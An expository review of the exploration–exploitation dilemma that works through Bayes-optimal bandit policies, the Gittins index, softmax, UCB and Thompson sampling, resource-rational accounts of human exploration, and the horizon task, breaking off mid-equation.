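# Resource-rational exploration in people and in meta-learned reinforcement-learning agents

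## The exploration problem and the main strategies for solving it

The exploration–exploitation dilemma arises when someone must choose repeatedly under uncertainty. Exploitation means taking the option that currently looks best, which may leave a better one undiscovered. Exploration means choosing another option in a way that can improve later choices, but repeated exploration gives up payoffs along the way. Statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists have studied the dilemma, which occurs in clinical trials, online advertising and the search for food. One hypothesis is that people handle it as well as a mind with limited computation can. Judging this hypothesis requires knowing what an ideal chooser would do and which shortcuts might approximate that behavior.

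### A game with two arms

The standard laboratory version is the bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options, or "arms", and can learn their average payoffs only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson, a Yale biostatistician who saw no objection to using early results, however limited, to guide an experimenter's next steps. The problem soon became known for its difficulty. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that it exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War, and that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

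In a game with two arms, each arm has a fixed average payoff that the player doesn't know, and individual payoffs vary around that average with a variance of 10. Before the first pull, the player's belief about each arm's average is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100, so either average could plausibly lie between about −20 and 20. The player pulls the first arm once and receives 8, but has not yet tried the second.

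Bayes' rule turns the payoff into a new belief. With normal distributions it amounts to a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed payoff, each weighted by its precision (one divided by the variance):

new variance = 1 / (1/100 + 1/10) = 9.09

new mean = 9.09 × (0/100 + 8/10) = 7.27

The player now expects 7.27 from the first arm, a little less than the payoff of 8, because part of that payoff was probably luck. The standard deviation of the belief has fallen from 10 to 3.02. Equivalently, the update moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the payoff. This fraction, the learning rate, is 100/(100 + 10), or 0.91. On a second pull of the same arm, the rate would be only 0.48, because the player would already know a good deal about the arm.

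Write Q₁ and Q₂ for the two estimated averages and σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations around them. Three quantities then describe the player's position:

- value difference: V = Q₁ − Q₂ = 7.27 − 0 = 7.27
- relative uncertainty: RU = σ₁ − σ₂ = 3.02 − 10 = −6.98
- total uncertainty: TU = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) = √(9.09 + 100) = 10.44

The first arm looks 7.27 points better than the second, and the player knows much more about it. The player's total uncertainty about the two arms is still high.

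### The ideal solution

Whether the player should explore depends on the horizon, meaning the number of choices still to come. If only one choice remains, the player should take the first arm, because there is no later choice for new knowledge to improve. With more choices left, trying the second arm still gives up 7.27 points of expected payoff on that pull, and it changes the player's mind only if the arm yields more than 8, which has a probability of about 22%. But if it does, the player can use the second arm for the rest of the game. Averaged over everything the second arm might yield, the better of the two estimates after one trial is 8.50, a gain of 1.22 for each later choice, so six later choices are enough to make up the loss. With ten choices left, trying the second arm once and then settling on whichever looks better gives 76.5 points on average, against 72.7 for staying with the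 first. With two choices left, the same plan gives 8.5 against 14.5.

Even this plan is too crude. Suppose the second arm pays 6. Its estimate becomes 5.45, below that of the first arm but close enough that another pull may be worthwhile, and the player faces the original question again with new beliefs. A full solution has to settle all such later questions before it can settle the first one. The usual method works backwards from the end. Let W(b, n) be the most that a player with beliefs b can expect to earn from n remaining choices. Then

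W(b, n) = max over arms a of { Qₐ + average of W(b′, n − 1) }

where b′ stands for the beliefs that would follow the payoff from arm a, and the average runs over all payoffs that arm might give. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is where information has its value, since a pull that pays little can still lead to beliefs from which the player chooses better. The rule that solves this equation is the Bayes-optimal policy: it earns the most on average, given the prior beliefs and unlimited computation. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, set the problem up in the same way, as planning over every possible history of choices and rewards.

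The difficulty is the number of possible histories. In the example, a single pull can have a continuum of outcomes. If each reward is either 0 or 1, beliefs reduce to counts of successes and failures on each arm, and the computation can be counted exactly. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives the number of evaluations for K arms and T rounds as (T − 1)! / [(2K)! (T − 2K − 1)!]. For 100 rounds, this is about 3.8 million with two arms and 1.1 billion with three.

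The optimal policy is therefore intractable for problems with many arms or complex payoffs, but computers can find it for small games. Many writers call it intractable without making this distinction. Jacko lists their claim among the myths of the field and shows that an ordinary desktop computer can find the optimal policy for two arms with yes-or-no payoffs in a few minutes for about 1,000 rounds, and in a few days for about 4,000. Earlier papers had mostly stopped near 100 rounds. A psychologist who runs games of ten choices can thus compare people with the optimum, or with a close numerical approximation to it. These results don't show whether people could do such a calculation between choices.

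### The case that the Gittins index solves

In the 1970s the mathematician John Gittins showed that, in one important case, the player can solve the problem by giving each arm a score computed from that arm alone and always pulling the arm with the highest score. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the principle as comparing every uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

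Their introductory example uses boxes instead of slot machines. A player has an open box worth 10 and can open either or both of two closed boxes for 1 each, but can keep only one prize. Box A holds 14 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. Box B holds 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. Someone who looks one step ahead opens A, because opening A and then stopping is worth 11 on average, compared with 10.6 for B. Yet the player does better to open B first and then A only if B is empty, which earns 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for starting with A. The index gives the right order. A closed box's index is the size of the sure prize at which opening the box stops being worth the fee. It is 12 for A and 13 for B, so the player should open B first.

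For an arm in a bandit task, the sure prize becomes a steady payment per round. The index is the payment at which the player would be indifferent between taking it and playing the arm with the freedom to quit at any time. If a payoff one round later counts only d times as much, with d below 1, then

index = max over quitting rules of (expected discounted payoff before quitting) / (expected discounted number of rounds before quitting)

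Uncertainty makes an arm more attractive because the player can leave it if it turns out to be bad and stay if it turns out to be good. Villar and colleagues tabulate the index for arms that succeed or fail, with d at 0.99 and every success rate equally likely at the start. An untried arm has an expected success rate of 0.5 and an index of 0.87. An arm with one success and two failures has an expected rate of 0.40 and an index of 0.673, while an arm with five successes and five failures has an expected rate of 0.50 and an index of 0.650. The optimal player therefore chooses the first of these two arms, even though it has done worse so far. Using the index also greatly reduces computation, requiring about 4,900 evaluations for 100 rounds regardless of the number of arms.

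For bandit tasks, the theorem requires an endless game with this kind of geometric discounting, and independent arms that change only when played. Most experiments instead have a fixed last round, and the index policy is then no longer optimal in general (Lattimore, 2015, *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*). The value of knowledge now depends on how many rounds are left to use it. Villar and colleagues compute a modified index that takes the remaining rounds into account. With 80 rounds to go, the arm with one success and two failures still has a higher index than the arm with five of each (0.655 versus 0.638). With 40 to go, its index is slightly lower, and on the last round the indices are simply the expected success rates, 0.40 and 0.50. The modified index approximates the optimum well, but not exactly.

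### Three simpler rules

Most strategies researchers have proposed for people and machines involve no planning. They use current estimates, and some also use the current uncertainty in those estimates.

Boltzmann exploration, also known as softmax, chooses better-looking options more often. Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration*, present it as a refinement of choosing the best-looking option most of the time and a random other one now and then, a cruder rule that treats a near miss and a hopeless option alike. Under Boltzmann exploration the probability of choosing an arm is proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, so that with two arms

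P(first arm) = exp(Q₁/τ) / [exp(Q₁/τ) + exp(Q₂/τ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−V/τ)]

The "temperature" τ sets the amount of randomness. As it approaches zero, the rule almost always picks the arm with the higher estimate, and as it grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. In the example, the first arm has an 81% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 5 and a 67% chance at a temperature of 10. The formula doesn't include the two standard deviations, so the player would choose the same way after a thousand pulls of each arm, provided the estimates still differed by 7.27.

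An upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the highest total:

score of an arm = Q + βσ

The weight β is the number of points of estimated payoff that one point of standard deviation is worth. The first arm scores 7.27 + 3.02β and the second 0 + 10β, so the second scores higher when β exceeds 7.27/6.98, or about 1.04. The player always exploits when β is below that threshold and always explores when it is above. Real choices are less regular than this, so psychological models usually add noise to the scores.

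The version of UCB best known in computer science, which Lattimore sets out, computes the bonus from counts. After every arm has been pulled once, the bonus for an arm pulled n times by round t is √(α log t / n), where α is a constant. This version would send the player straight to the second arm in the example. In the long run, its regret, the expected shortfall against a player who knew the best arm from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and no strategy that does reasonably well in every game can have regret that grows more slowly. But the bonus on a neglected arm keeps rising as the game goes on, while the value of information falls towards zero as the end approaches. This mismatch leads to high regret in games of limited length. Jacko finds that two standard settings of the rule lead to five to ten times the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy, and that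 a much smaller, tuned bonus still leads to about twice the optimal policy's regret.

Thompson sampling, the rule that goes back to the 1933 paper, draws one plausible value for each arm from the player's current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. In the example one draw comes from a normal distribution with mean 7.27 and standard deviation 3.02, and the other from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The difference between them is itself normal, with mean V and standard deviation TU. Hence

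P(first arm) = Φ(V/TU) = Φ(7.27/10.44) = Φ(0.70) ≈ 0.76

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The same 76% is the probability, on the player's present beliefs, that the first arm really has the higher average. Thompson sampling picks each arm as often as that arm is likely to be the best, and so its randomness fades without any adjustment as the player learns.

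How much the shortcuts lose depends on the game. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial with 148 patients and two treatments, one successful in 30% of cases and the other in 50%. Always giving the better treatment would have cured 74 patients on average. The Gittins index cured 70.2, UCB 66.0, a damped form of Thompson sampling 64.9, and equal allocation 59.2. Pure exploitation, which always gives the treatment with the best record so far, cured 67.8, more than either UCB or Thompson sampling. It was also by far the riskiest of these methods, because an unlucky start could lock the trial into the worse treatment. The number of cures had a standard deviation of 12.0 across simulated trials, compared with 6.6 for UCB and Thompson sampling. Someone who explores very little may therefore do well on average, so success in a game is a poor measure of how well someone explores.

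### Directed and random exploration

Researchers usually classify these rules by how uncertainty affects the choice. Directed exploration favours an option because the chooser knows less about it, and UCB is the standard example. Random exploration relies on variability in choice, as in Boltzmann exploration and Thompson sampling. This variability is fixed in Boltzmann exploration but grows with uncertainty in Thompson sampling.

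Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, offer a sharper criterion, which is that a directed rule can make an option with a lower estimate the most likely choice. In the example, with a bonus weight of 1.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 5 added to each score, UCB picks the first arm, which has the higher estimate, only about 33% of the time. Thompson sampling with two arms and normal beliefs always picks the arm with the higher estimate at least 50% of the time, and more uncertainty only moves that figure closer to 50%.

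The two kinds of rule also respond to different quantities. Suppose the player had also tried the second arm once, and it had paid 0. The estimates would still be 7.27 and 0, but the player would know as much about the second arm as about the first.

| | Second arm untried | Second arm has paid 0 once |
|---|---|---|
| Value difference | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| Relative uncertainty | −6.98 | 0 |
| Total uncertainty | 10.44 | 4.26 |
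| Boltzmann exploration (τ = 5) | first arm, 81% | first arm, 81% |
| UCB without noise (β = 1.5) | second arm | first arm |
| Thompson sampling | first arm, 76% | first arm, 96% |

UCB's choice can change when the options no longer differ in uncertainty, whereas Thompson sampling becomes more consistent as total uncertainty falls. An experimenter can therefore test for each kind of exploration by varying relative and total uncertainty separately. *Uncertainty and exploration* (Gershman, 2018) did this and found that people use both kinds.

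A single equation can hold all three rules. Binz and Schulz use a regression known as the hybrid model, in which

P(first arm) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

When only w₁ is above zero, choices depend on the value difference alone, much as in Boltzmann exploration. Adding a positive w₂ gives a noisy form of UCB. RU is negative in the example, so this term moves choices towards the untried arm. Setting w₃ to 1 and the other two weights to zero gives Thompson sampling exactly. Researchers can fit the weights to a person's choices to see how closely those choices resemble each rule.

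The classification is less clear with more than two arms. Suppose two arms have each paid 1 once, so both have an estimate of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 3.02, while a third is untried and has an estimate of 0. Thompson sampling picks the untried arm about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. The untried arm is picked most often, despite having the lowest estimate, because its draws vary so widely that they often exceed those of both other arms. If one of the tried arms is removed, the effect disappears, and the remaining tried arm is picked 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that Thompson sampling is strictly a random strategy only when there are two arms.

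## The theoretical case that limited minds should explore this way

Boltzmann exploration, UCB and Thompson sampling all earn less on average than the Bayes-optimal policy, but they need far less calculation. Using them is a mistake only if the extra reward from the optimal policy is worth more than the time and effort of calculating it. In the two-arm game with ten choices left, someone who works out that the second arm is worth trying gains a little under four points over someone who stays with the first. If working this out takes time or effort worth more than that, staying with the first arm is the better policy overall. The resource-rational hypothesis generalises this comparison.

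### From Simon to resource-rational analysis

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a rational way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. His best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. He wrote that part of a limited creature's environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". According to *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), research then divided. Simon's followers looked for simple rules that work well in natural settings, while Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman catalogued the errors that people's shortcuts produce. Lieder and Griffiths complain that the second group often used the term "bounded rationality" without specifying the limits or how they affect performance, so many different mental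 mechanisms could fit such an account.

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a more exact method, rational analysis, in which a researcher specifies a person's goal and environment, derives the best behavior and compares it with data. Anderson assumed as little as possible about computational limits, so in a bandit task this method leads to the Bayes-optimal policy.

Computer scientists supplied a way to include the limits. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), among others, studied programs that have to act in real time on limited hardware. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better, so the standard is attainable by definition. Comparing whole programs instead of single actions also avoids a regress. If people had to calculate how long to think before each choice, they would also have to decide how long to spend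 on that calculation. A bounded-optimal program does not need to include this calculation, because a designer or natural selection could have found the program in advance. Philosophers still dispute how far cognitive limits should shape theories of rationality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*.

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. In simplified notation, the best rule for a given mind is

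best rule = argmax over rules h that the mind can run of { expected reward from h − expected cost of running h }

The cost depends on how long the rule takes, how much mental capacity it occupies and what that capacity would be worth elsewhere. Some researchers set a cap instead of a price:

best rule = argmax over rules h of { expected reward from h }, subject to cost of h ≤ C

Lieder and Griffiths treat the cap as a special case in which all the permitted rules carry the same penalty for thinking. The two formulas can still lead to different predictions. If an experimenter multiplies all payoffs by ten, the penalty in the first formula shrinks relative to reward, so the player should think more. Under the second formula, the best rule stays the same because the multiplication doesn't change how the rules rank.

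Their method, resource-rational analysis, has five steps:

1. Describe the problem and its ideal solution.
2. Specify the algorithms that the mind might use, what they cost, and what a closer approximation to the ideal is worth.
3. Find the algorithm with the best trade-off.
4. Compare its predictions with data.
5. If they disagree, revise the description of the problem or of the limits, and repeat. Stop when the assumptions are realistic enough.

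For the two-arm game, the ideal solution is the Bayes-optimal policy, and the candidate algorithms might be all the weightings of value difference, relative uncertainty and total uncertainty in the hybrid model. The researcher would still need to decide how much to penalize each weighting for the computational resources it uses, since the rules of the game don't determine this.

### The argument, premise by premise

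Applied to exploration, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Optimal exploration costs too much.
2. Simpler rules cost much less and lose little.
3. Evolution, development and learning have tuned minds to this trade-off.
4. People should therefore mix simple strategies, in proportions that depend on their capacity and the task.

Optimal exploration almost certainly takes too much computation in long or complicated problems. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, notes that solving sequential decision problems exactly is intractable in general. The burden is less obvious in short games. With two arms, yes-or-no payoffs and ten rounds, Villar and colleagues' formula gives only 126 evaluations. A computer can do these easily, but they are a lot for a person who spends a second or two on each choice. The argument can hold even when the optimum is within reach, as long as finding it takes more effort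 than it is worth. Nobody can judge that without a figure for the effort.

Peterson and Verstynen (2021), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, reject the usual statement of the problem and argue that the goal of exploration should be learning for its own sake. They prove that it is then optimal to be curious when information is worth more than reward, and to seek reward otherwise. This rule takes little computation because it solves a different problem. A player who wants the most points from ten choices still has to work out how many points information is worth, which is the hard part of the original calculation. But if people do value information for itself, an experimenter who scores them only by points may mistake one of their goals for a limitation.

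How much reward a simpler rule loses depends on the game. In Villar and colleagues' simulated trial, a damped form of Thompson sampling took more computation than pure exploitation and cured fewer patients on average. Someone who weighed only average reward against computation would have had good reason not to explore deliberately, although someone who feared an unlucky start might have disagreed. The premise therefore supports simple rules in general, but it supports directed or random exploration only in games where the extra reward outweighs the extra computation.

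Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have mostly solved the optimisation problem already, so a person can usually rely on a simple rule instead of solving it in their head. They expect the result to be imperfect, because experience and the processes of adaptation are both limited. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) distinguish meta-reasoning, which allocates time and effort within a task, from meta-learning, which uses experience of many tasks to improve learning itself. A person who explores well may be good at either.

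The evidence for tuning is mixed. A well-studied model specifies how much evidence people should gather to earn the most points per second when judging whether more dots are moving left or right. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence than this bounded-optimal model does, and so decide more slowly. In contrast, *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes people who avoid uncertain options when overall uncertainty is highest, and who decide faster as a result without learning less. People may also be tuned to a different environment from the one they are tested in. Someone used to changing payoffs may keep checking a poor option in a game where payoffs are fixed, which will look wasteful.

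Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because the best rule a limited mind can use could be a single strategy, or a habit that resembles neither UCB nor Thompson sampling. Isaac Davis objects in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that work on bounded rationality commonly assumes people approximate the normative solution to a statistical inference problem, which restricts researchers to an unnecessarily narrow range of models. The objection applies to the hybrid model, which contains only the kinds of estimates and uncertainties that a Bayesian would compute. To show that a limited mind should mix directed and random exploration, a researcher has to choose a penalty for using mental resources, derive the best rule under that penalty, and find that the rule includes both strategies.

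### Storage and thinking time

One resource that may be limited is storage, the information needed to specify a rule. Binz and Schulz limit it by restricting the description length of a network's weights. Ranking rules by storage can give a very different order from ranking them by running time. The recursion that defines the Bayes-optimal policy takes one line to write down but may take millions of evaluations to run, whereas a table with the right choice for every possible history would be quick to consult but enormous to store. If storage were the only limit, a player with enough time could store the recursion and play perfectly. A network that does a fixed amount of processing per choice can't use extra time to save storage, so its weights must contain whatever approximation it uses.

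Storage capacity also changes slowly, so a storage limit can't easily explain why the same person explores differently under time pressure, though it might explain differences between people.

Thinking time, by contrast, can vary from one choice to the next. Oh and Gobet summarise the standard treatment, in which each possible computation has a "value of computation": the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the thinking. In *Deep exploration as a unifying account of explore-exploit behavior*, Wilson, Wang and colleagues (2020) show how limited thinking could produce both directed and random exploration. They propose that people simulate a few possible futures, each extending far ahead. Looking far ahead reveals the later benefits of information, which leads to directed exploration, while relying on only a few simulations makes decisions variable, which leads to random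 exploration.

A simplified calculation for the two-arm game shows how this can happen. The player imagines a possible world by drawing a true average for each arm from current beliefs, then imagines a payoff from one trial of the second arm. In this world, the player compares staying with the first arm until the end to trying the second arm once and then keeping whichever arm has the higher estimate. If the player imagines only one world, the trial looks worthwhile exactly when the second arm has the higher drawn average. This happens 24% of the time, as in Thompson sampling, whatever the horizon.

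A player can also imagine many worlds and average the results. With ten choices left, trying the unknown second arm gains 3.7 points on average, but the gain varies between imagined worlds with a standard deviation of about 41 points. A player who averages 100 worlds therefore tries the second arm about 82% of the time, and one who averages 1,000 tries it more than 99% of the time. With two choices left, trying it loses about 6 points on average, and the standard deviation is only 13, so a player who averages 100 worlds almost never does. For the player who averages 100 worlds, a longer horizon makes the second arm more attractive and the choice less predictable, so the same process increases both directed and random exploration.

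In Wilson and colleagues' model, running more simulations should lead to more directed exploration, less random exploration and slower responses. They found this pattern in people's choices and response times, both between participants and within the same participant. Response time is only an indirect sign of how many simulations someone has run, since people may also slow down because a choice is close or their attention has wandered. Siyu Wang tested the proposal on a different task, in which people decided when to stop, in *An Investigation of Decision Noise and Horizon-Adaptive Exploration in the Explore-Exploit Dilemma* (2020). Deep exploration accounted for changes in both their stopping threshold and their variability. This makes it less likely that the model fits only one game, but it doesn't show directly that people run such simulations.

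### Information in the policy and in what is learned

Other researchers measure cost as information. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations, or "states". In Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman's account, policy compression, a policy is costly to the extent that actions depend on the state. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load*, write the objective of this family of models as

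maximise E[Q(S, A)] subject to I(S; A) ≤ R

Here S is the state, A is the action, and Q is the action's long-run value. I(S; A) is mutual information, or how much an observer learns about the action from knowing the state, and R is the person's capacity.

Suppose that a light is red or green with equal probability and each colour has its own correct button, worth one point. Pressing the correct button every time requires 0.69 nats of information about the light per choice. Ignoring the light requires no information and earns half a point on average. If each nat used subtracts one point from the score, the best policy is a noisy one that presses the correct button 73% of the time, because allowing some mistakes reduces the information needed to 0.11 nats.

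This noise isn't necessarily exploration. Arumugam and colleagues point out that such models describe the end product of learning and lack a principled mechanism for exploring, because they include no beliefs about an unknown environment. In a bandit task with fixed payoffs, only the player's knowledge and the horizon change between choices. If a researcher treats these as the state, policy compression implies that people with less capacity should adjust their choices less to uncertainty and the horizon.

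Arumugam and colleagues instead put the cost on what the player tries to learn. Finding the single best arm among a thousand takes more information than finding a good one, so a player with little time may do better to aim for a good one. Formally, the player chooses a target action for each possible environment so as to

maximise E[U(target, environment)] − λ × I(environment; target)

where U is the reward and λ is the price of a nat. The player then draws one environment from current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and takes the target action for it. If information is free, the target is always the best arm and the method is ordinary Thompson sampling. A higher price leads to a target that depends less on the environment. In simulations with ten arms, some intermediate settings approached optimal performance faster than ordinary Thompson sampling did.

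In another simulation, Arumugam and colleagues gave the agent three arms with estimates of −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the penalty per nat of information was below about 0.1 points, the agent's choices matched Thompson sampling. As the penalty rose, the agent stopped choosing the arm with the lowest estimate, then the middle one, until it chose only the arm with the highest. Above about 10 points per nat, its choices became more even again, approaching equal odds for all three arms.

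The return to equal odds doesn't follow from the formula. Like choosing evenly, always choosing the best-looking arm uses no information about the environment, but it earns 1 point on average instead of 0. The exact solution is pure exploitation at every information penalty of 1 point per nat or more. The return to equal odds probably comes from the iterative algorithm that computes the target. If the algorithm starts from equal odds, it needs more steps to reach exploitation when the penalty is higher, so stopping early would produce this pattern.

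Equal odds would be the right limit under a different cost, one that charges for any departure from choosing evenly. If the charge is proportional to the information-theoretic distance from equal odds, the best rule is exactly Boltzmann exploration, with the price of a nat as its temperature. Three definitions of cost then lead to three different predictions for the two-arm game with ten choices left:

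| What is costly | Chance of choosing the familiar first arm when the resource is free | Chance when it is extremely scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining futures (simplified deep exploration) | 0% | 76% |
| Learning about the environment (capacity-limited Thompson sampling, exact solution) | 76% | 100% |
| Departing from equal odds (Boltzmann exploration) | 100% | 50% |

A person with very little capacity should choose more randomly than one with plenty under the first and third definitions, but less randomly under the second. The untried arm should become less appealing under the first two and be chosen more often under the third. Experiments on mental load can help separate these accounts, but evidence that load changes exploration doesn't by itself support any of them.

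Capacity-limited Thompson sampling reduces the information an agent has to gather from the world, but not the computation it has to do. The method assumes perfect Bayesian inference and doesn't count the work this takes. To calculate the choice probabilities in the three-arm simulation, Arumugam and colleagues drew 50,000 samples from the agent's beliefs and ran an optimisation on them, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling needs only one sample to make a choice.

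### When randomness is rational

Random exploration faces an old objection from Bayesian decision theory. The expected reward of choosing at random among plans is a weighted average of the plans' expected rewards, so it can't exceed that of the best plan. A player who knows which plan is best should therefore follow it. In the two-arm game with ten choices left, tossing a fair coin to decide between staying with the first arm and trying the second once earns 74.6 points on average, about two fewer than always trying the second once.

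Icard finds two good reasons to randomise, setting aside cases where the choice itself influences the state of the world. One is that randomising can serve as a stopgap, because people sometimes have to act before they have worked out which fixed option is best. A footballer taking a penalty may have no time to outguess the goalkeeper, but choosing a side at random guarantees an even chance of going the opposite way from the goalkeeper.

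Limited memory provides a deeper reason to randomise, which holds even if thinking takes no time or effort. In one of Icard's examples, a driver will meet 35 stop signs. Ignoring a sign carries a 10% risk of a 20-point fine, and stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K points because wear on the car accumulates. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, at an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow this plan, because it requires keeping track of how many have been skipped. For this driver, the expected cost is 28.1 for always stopping, 71 for always skipping, and 27.4 for skipping each sign with a probability of 10%, so randomising comes close to the best plan without requiring memory.

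Memory can limit learning in a similar way. Icard describes an observer who must decide whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. Both are equally likely beforehand, and the observer's memory has only two states, one for each guess. Without randomness, the best method is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. This is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but barely more often than chance after 500, because even the 99% coin will almost certainly have landed tails by then. A little randomness helps by letting the observer undo a mistaken switch. If each heads after the switch has about a 3% chance of returning the observer to the 99% guess, the observer is right about 77% of the time, however many tosses follow.

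Limited memory may also lead some animals to randomise. Icard recounts a 1993 experiment by Armando Machado, in which pigeons pecked a left or right key and earned more food the more evenly they produced all sequences of a given length. They learned to alternate for single pecks and to repeat left-left-right-right for pairs. For triples, the shortest perfect solution is a pattern of eight pecks, which no pigeon learned. Almost all of them instead came to peck in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance. But the experiment rewarded variety itself, so it doesn't show that the pigeons randomised to gain information.

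In a bandit task, someone who can't keep count can try the weaker-looking arm with a probability of one fifth instead of on every fifth turn. This justifies some randomness, but not specifically randomness that grows with uncertainty, as in Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling and UCB both need an estimate and a standard deviation for each arm. If Thompson sampling uses fewer resources, the reason must be something other than memory, perhaps that it has no bonus to adjust when the horizon changes.

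### Could the hypothesis be wrong?

In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev accepted resource-rational analysis as a research method but objected that it sometimes turned into a claim that people make the best use of their limited resources. A researcher who keeps revising the supposed limits will usually find some set that makes behavior look nearly rational, whether or not that claim is true. To test it, Rahnev argued, researchers would have to specify each person's limits in advance and leave no free parameters.

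Lieder and Griffiths agreed with much of this. They replied that they assume bounded optimality in order to search efficiently through possible mechanisms, that its successes show the assumption is useful rather than true, and that they had never aimed to prove people rational. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't support the hypothesis that people explore as well as limited computation allows, which needs its own evidence.

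Other commentators questioned the choice of limits. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford pointed out that there was no principled way to choose them and that published analyses differed widely. To prevent "just-so" stories, Bates, Sims and Jacobs proposed expressing every limit as a channel capacity, a maximum rate of information. Lieder and Griffiths answered that a shortage of time differs from a shortage of working memory, so a single measure isn't enough. They said researchers can't invent limits freely, because any assumed limit must be supported by evidence or tested. They also agreed that the field needed better principles for identifying limits.

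Their rule is sensible but hard to follow, because poor performance can result from a real limit, a bad strategy or both. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that assuming bounded optimality solves this problem, because the researcher can then infer the limit from the behavior. But the researcher can't then use the same behavior as evidence that the strategy was optimal. Individual bad decisions also don't show that a strategy isn't resource-rational, since such a strategy only has to do well on average across the situations to which a person is adapted.

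Resource-rational accounts of exploration can be adjusted to fit opposite results, because penalizing different kinds of mental effort leads to opposite predictions. A researcher can attribute more random choices under cognitive load to the effort of imagining futures, and less random choices to the effort of learning. A fair test would first specify how the model penalizes the use of a mental resource, measure or manipulate that resource independently, and then predict choices that were not used to fit the model.

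## Choice experiments that separate directed from random exploration

A limited mind might explore by favouring unfamiliar options (directed exploration), by choosing more variably (random exploration), or by doing both. It is hard to tell which people do, because a player who tries an unfamiliar arm to learn about it presses the same button as one who picks it by accident. Psychologists have therefore designed bandit tasks in which the two kinds of exploration produce different patterns over many choices. Some vary the horizon, and others vary how uncertain the player is about each arm.

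### Why ordinary bandit games give unclear answers

In an ordinary bandit game, players mostly pull the arm they think pays more, so they learn most about that arm. By the middle of the game, the arm with the lower estimated reward is usually also the less familiar one. Reward and information are then confounded, so an observer can't easily tell which one the player is responding to.

Suppose that a player in the two-arm game has pulled the first arm seven times and the second twice. The estimates are now 6 and 2, so the value difference V is 4. The standard deviations are 1.19 and 2.18, so relative uncertainty RU is about −1, or minus a quarter of V. If RU always kept this ratio to V, a player who cared about both might choose according to

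P(first arm) = Φ(0.2V + 0.4RU) = Φ(0.2V − 0.1V) = Φ(0.1V)

Another player might ignore uncertainty and respond half as strongly to value, choosing the first arm with probability Φ(0.1V). The two players would behave identically, so no amount of data from such a game would show which one has an information bonus and which has more decision noise.

The correlation is weaker in real games because a run of good luck sometimes leads a player to pull a poor arm many times. Regression can then partly separate the two influences, but the result is imprecise and depends on how the researcher models learning.

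Geana (2015), in the Princeton doctoral thesis *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, suggests this confound as one possible reason why early studies disagreed. The thesis cites four studies from 1995 to 2009 that found evidence of directed exploration and two, from 2006 and 2011, that did not. The 2006 study, by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, used a restless bandit, a game in which each arm's average payoff drifts over time. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) describes a four-armed version in which players must keep updating their estimates because they don't know the full pattern of drift. The confound persists in such games because the arms that players neglect tend to be those that looked poor, and players become less certain about them with every round. The early studies also differed in other ways, so the confound may not explain the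 whole disagreement.

### The horizon task

In 2014 Robert Wilson, Andra Geana and colleagues published a game, now known as the horizon task, that removes the confound from one key choice. Geana's thesis reports the same experiment. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* lists the horizon task among the three most common bandit tasks with few arms.

Thirty-one Princeton students took part for course credit. Each played 320 games with two slot machines. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 100 points and varied around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8. One machine's average was near 40 or 60, and the other's differed from it by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points. The researchers told players that the averages stayed constant within a game and that one machine was always better on average. All earlier payoffs in the game stayed on the screen, so players had little to remember.

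The computer dictated the first four choices of every game. In some games the player had to try one machine once and the other three times, which gave unequal information about the two. In others the player had to try each machine twice. The player then had either one or six free choices, and the length of the machines on the screen showed how many remained.

Geana analyses only the first free choice because, up to that point, the computer determines how much the player knows about each machine, regardless of what the machines paid. From the second free choice on, players' own preferences influence what they learn, and the confound returns. At the first free choice, short and long games also differ only in the number of choices left.

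The analysis gives each option a value made up of three terms:

value = R + αI + Bs

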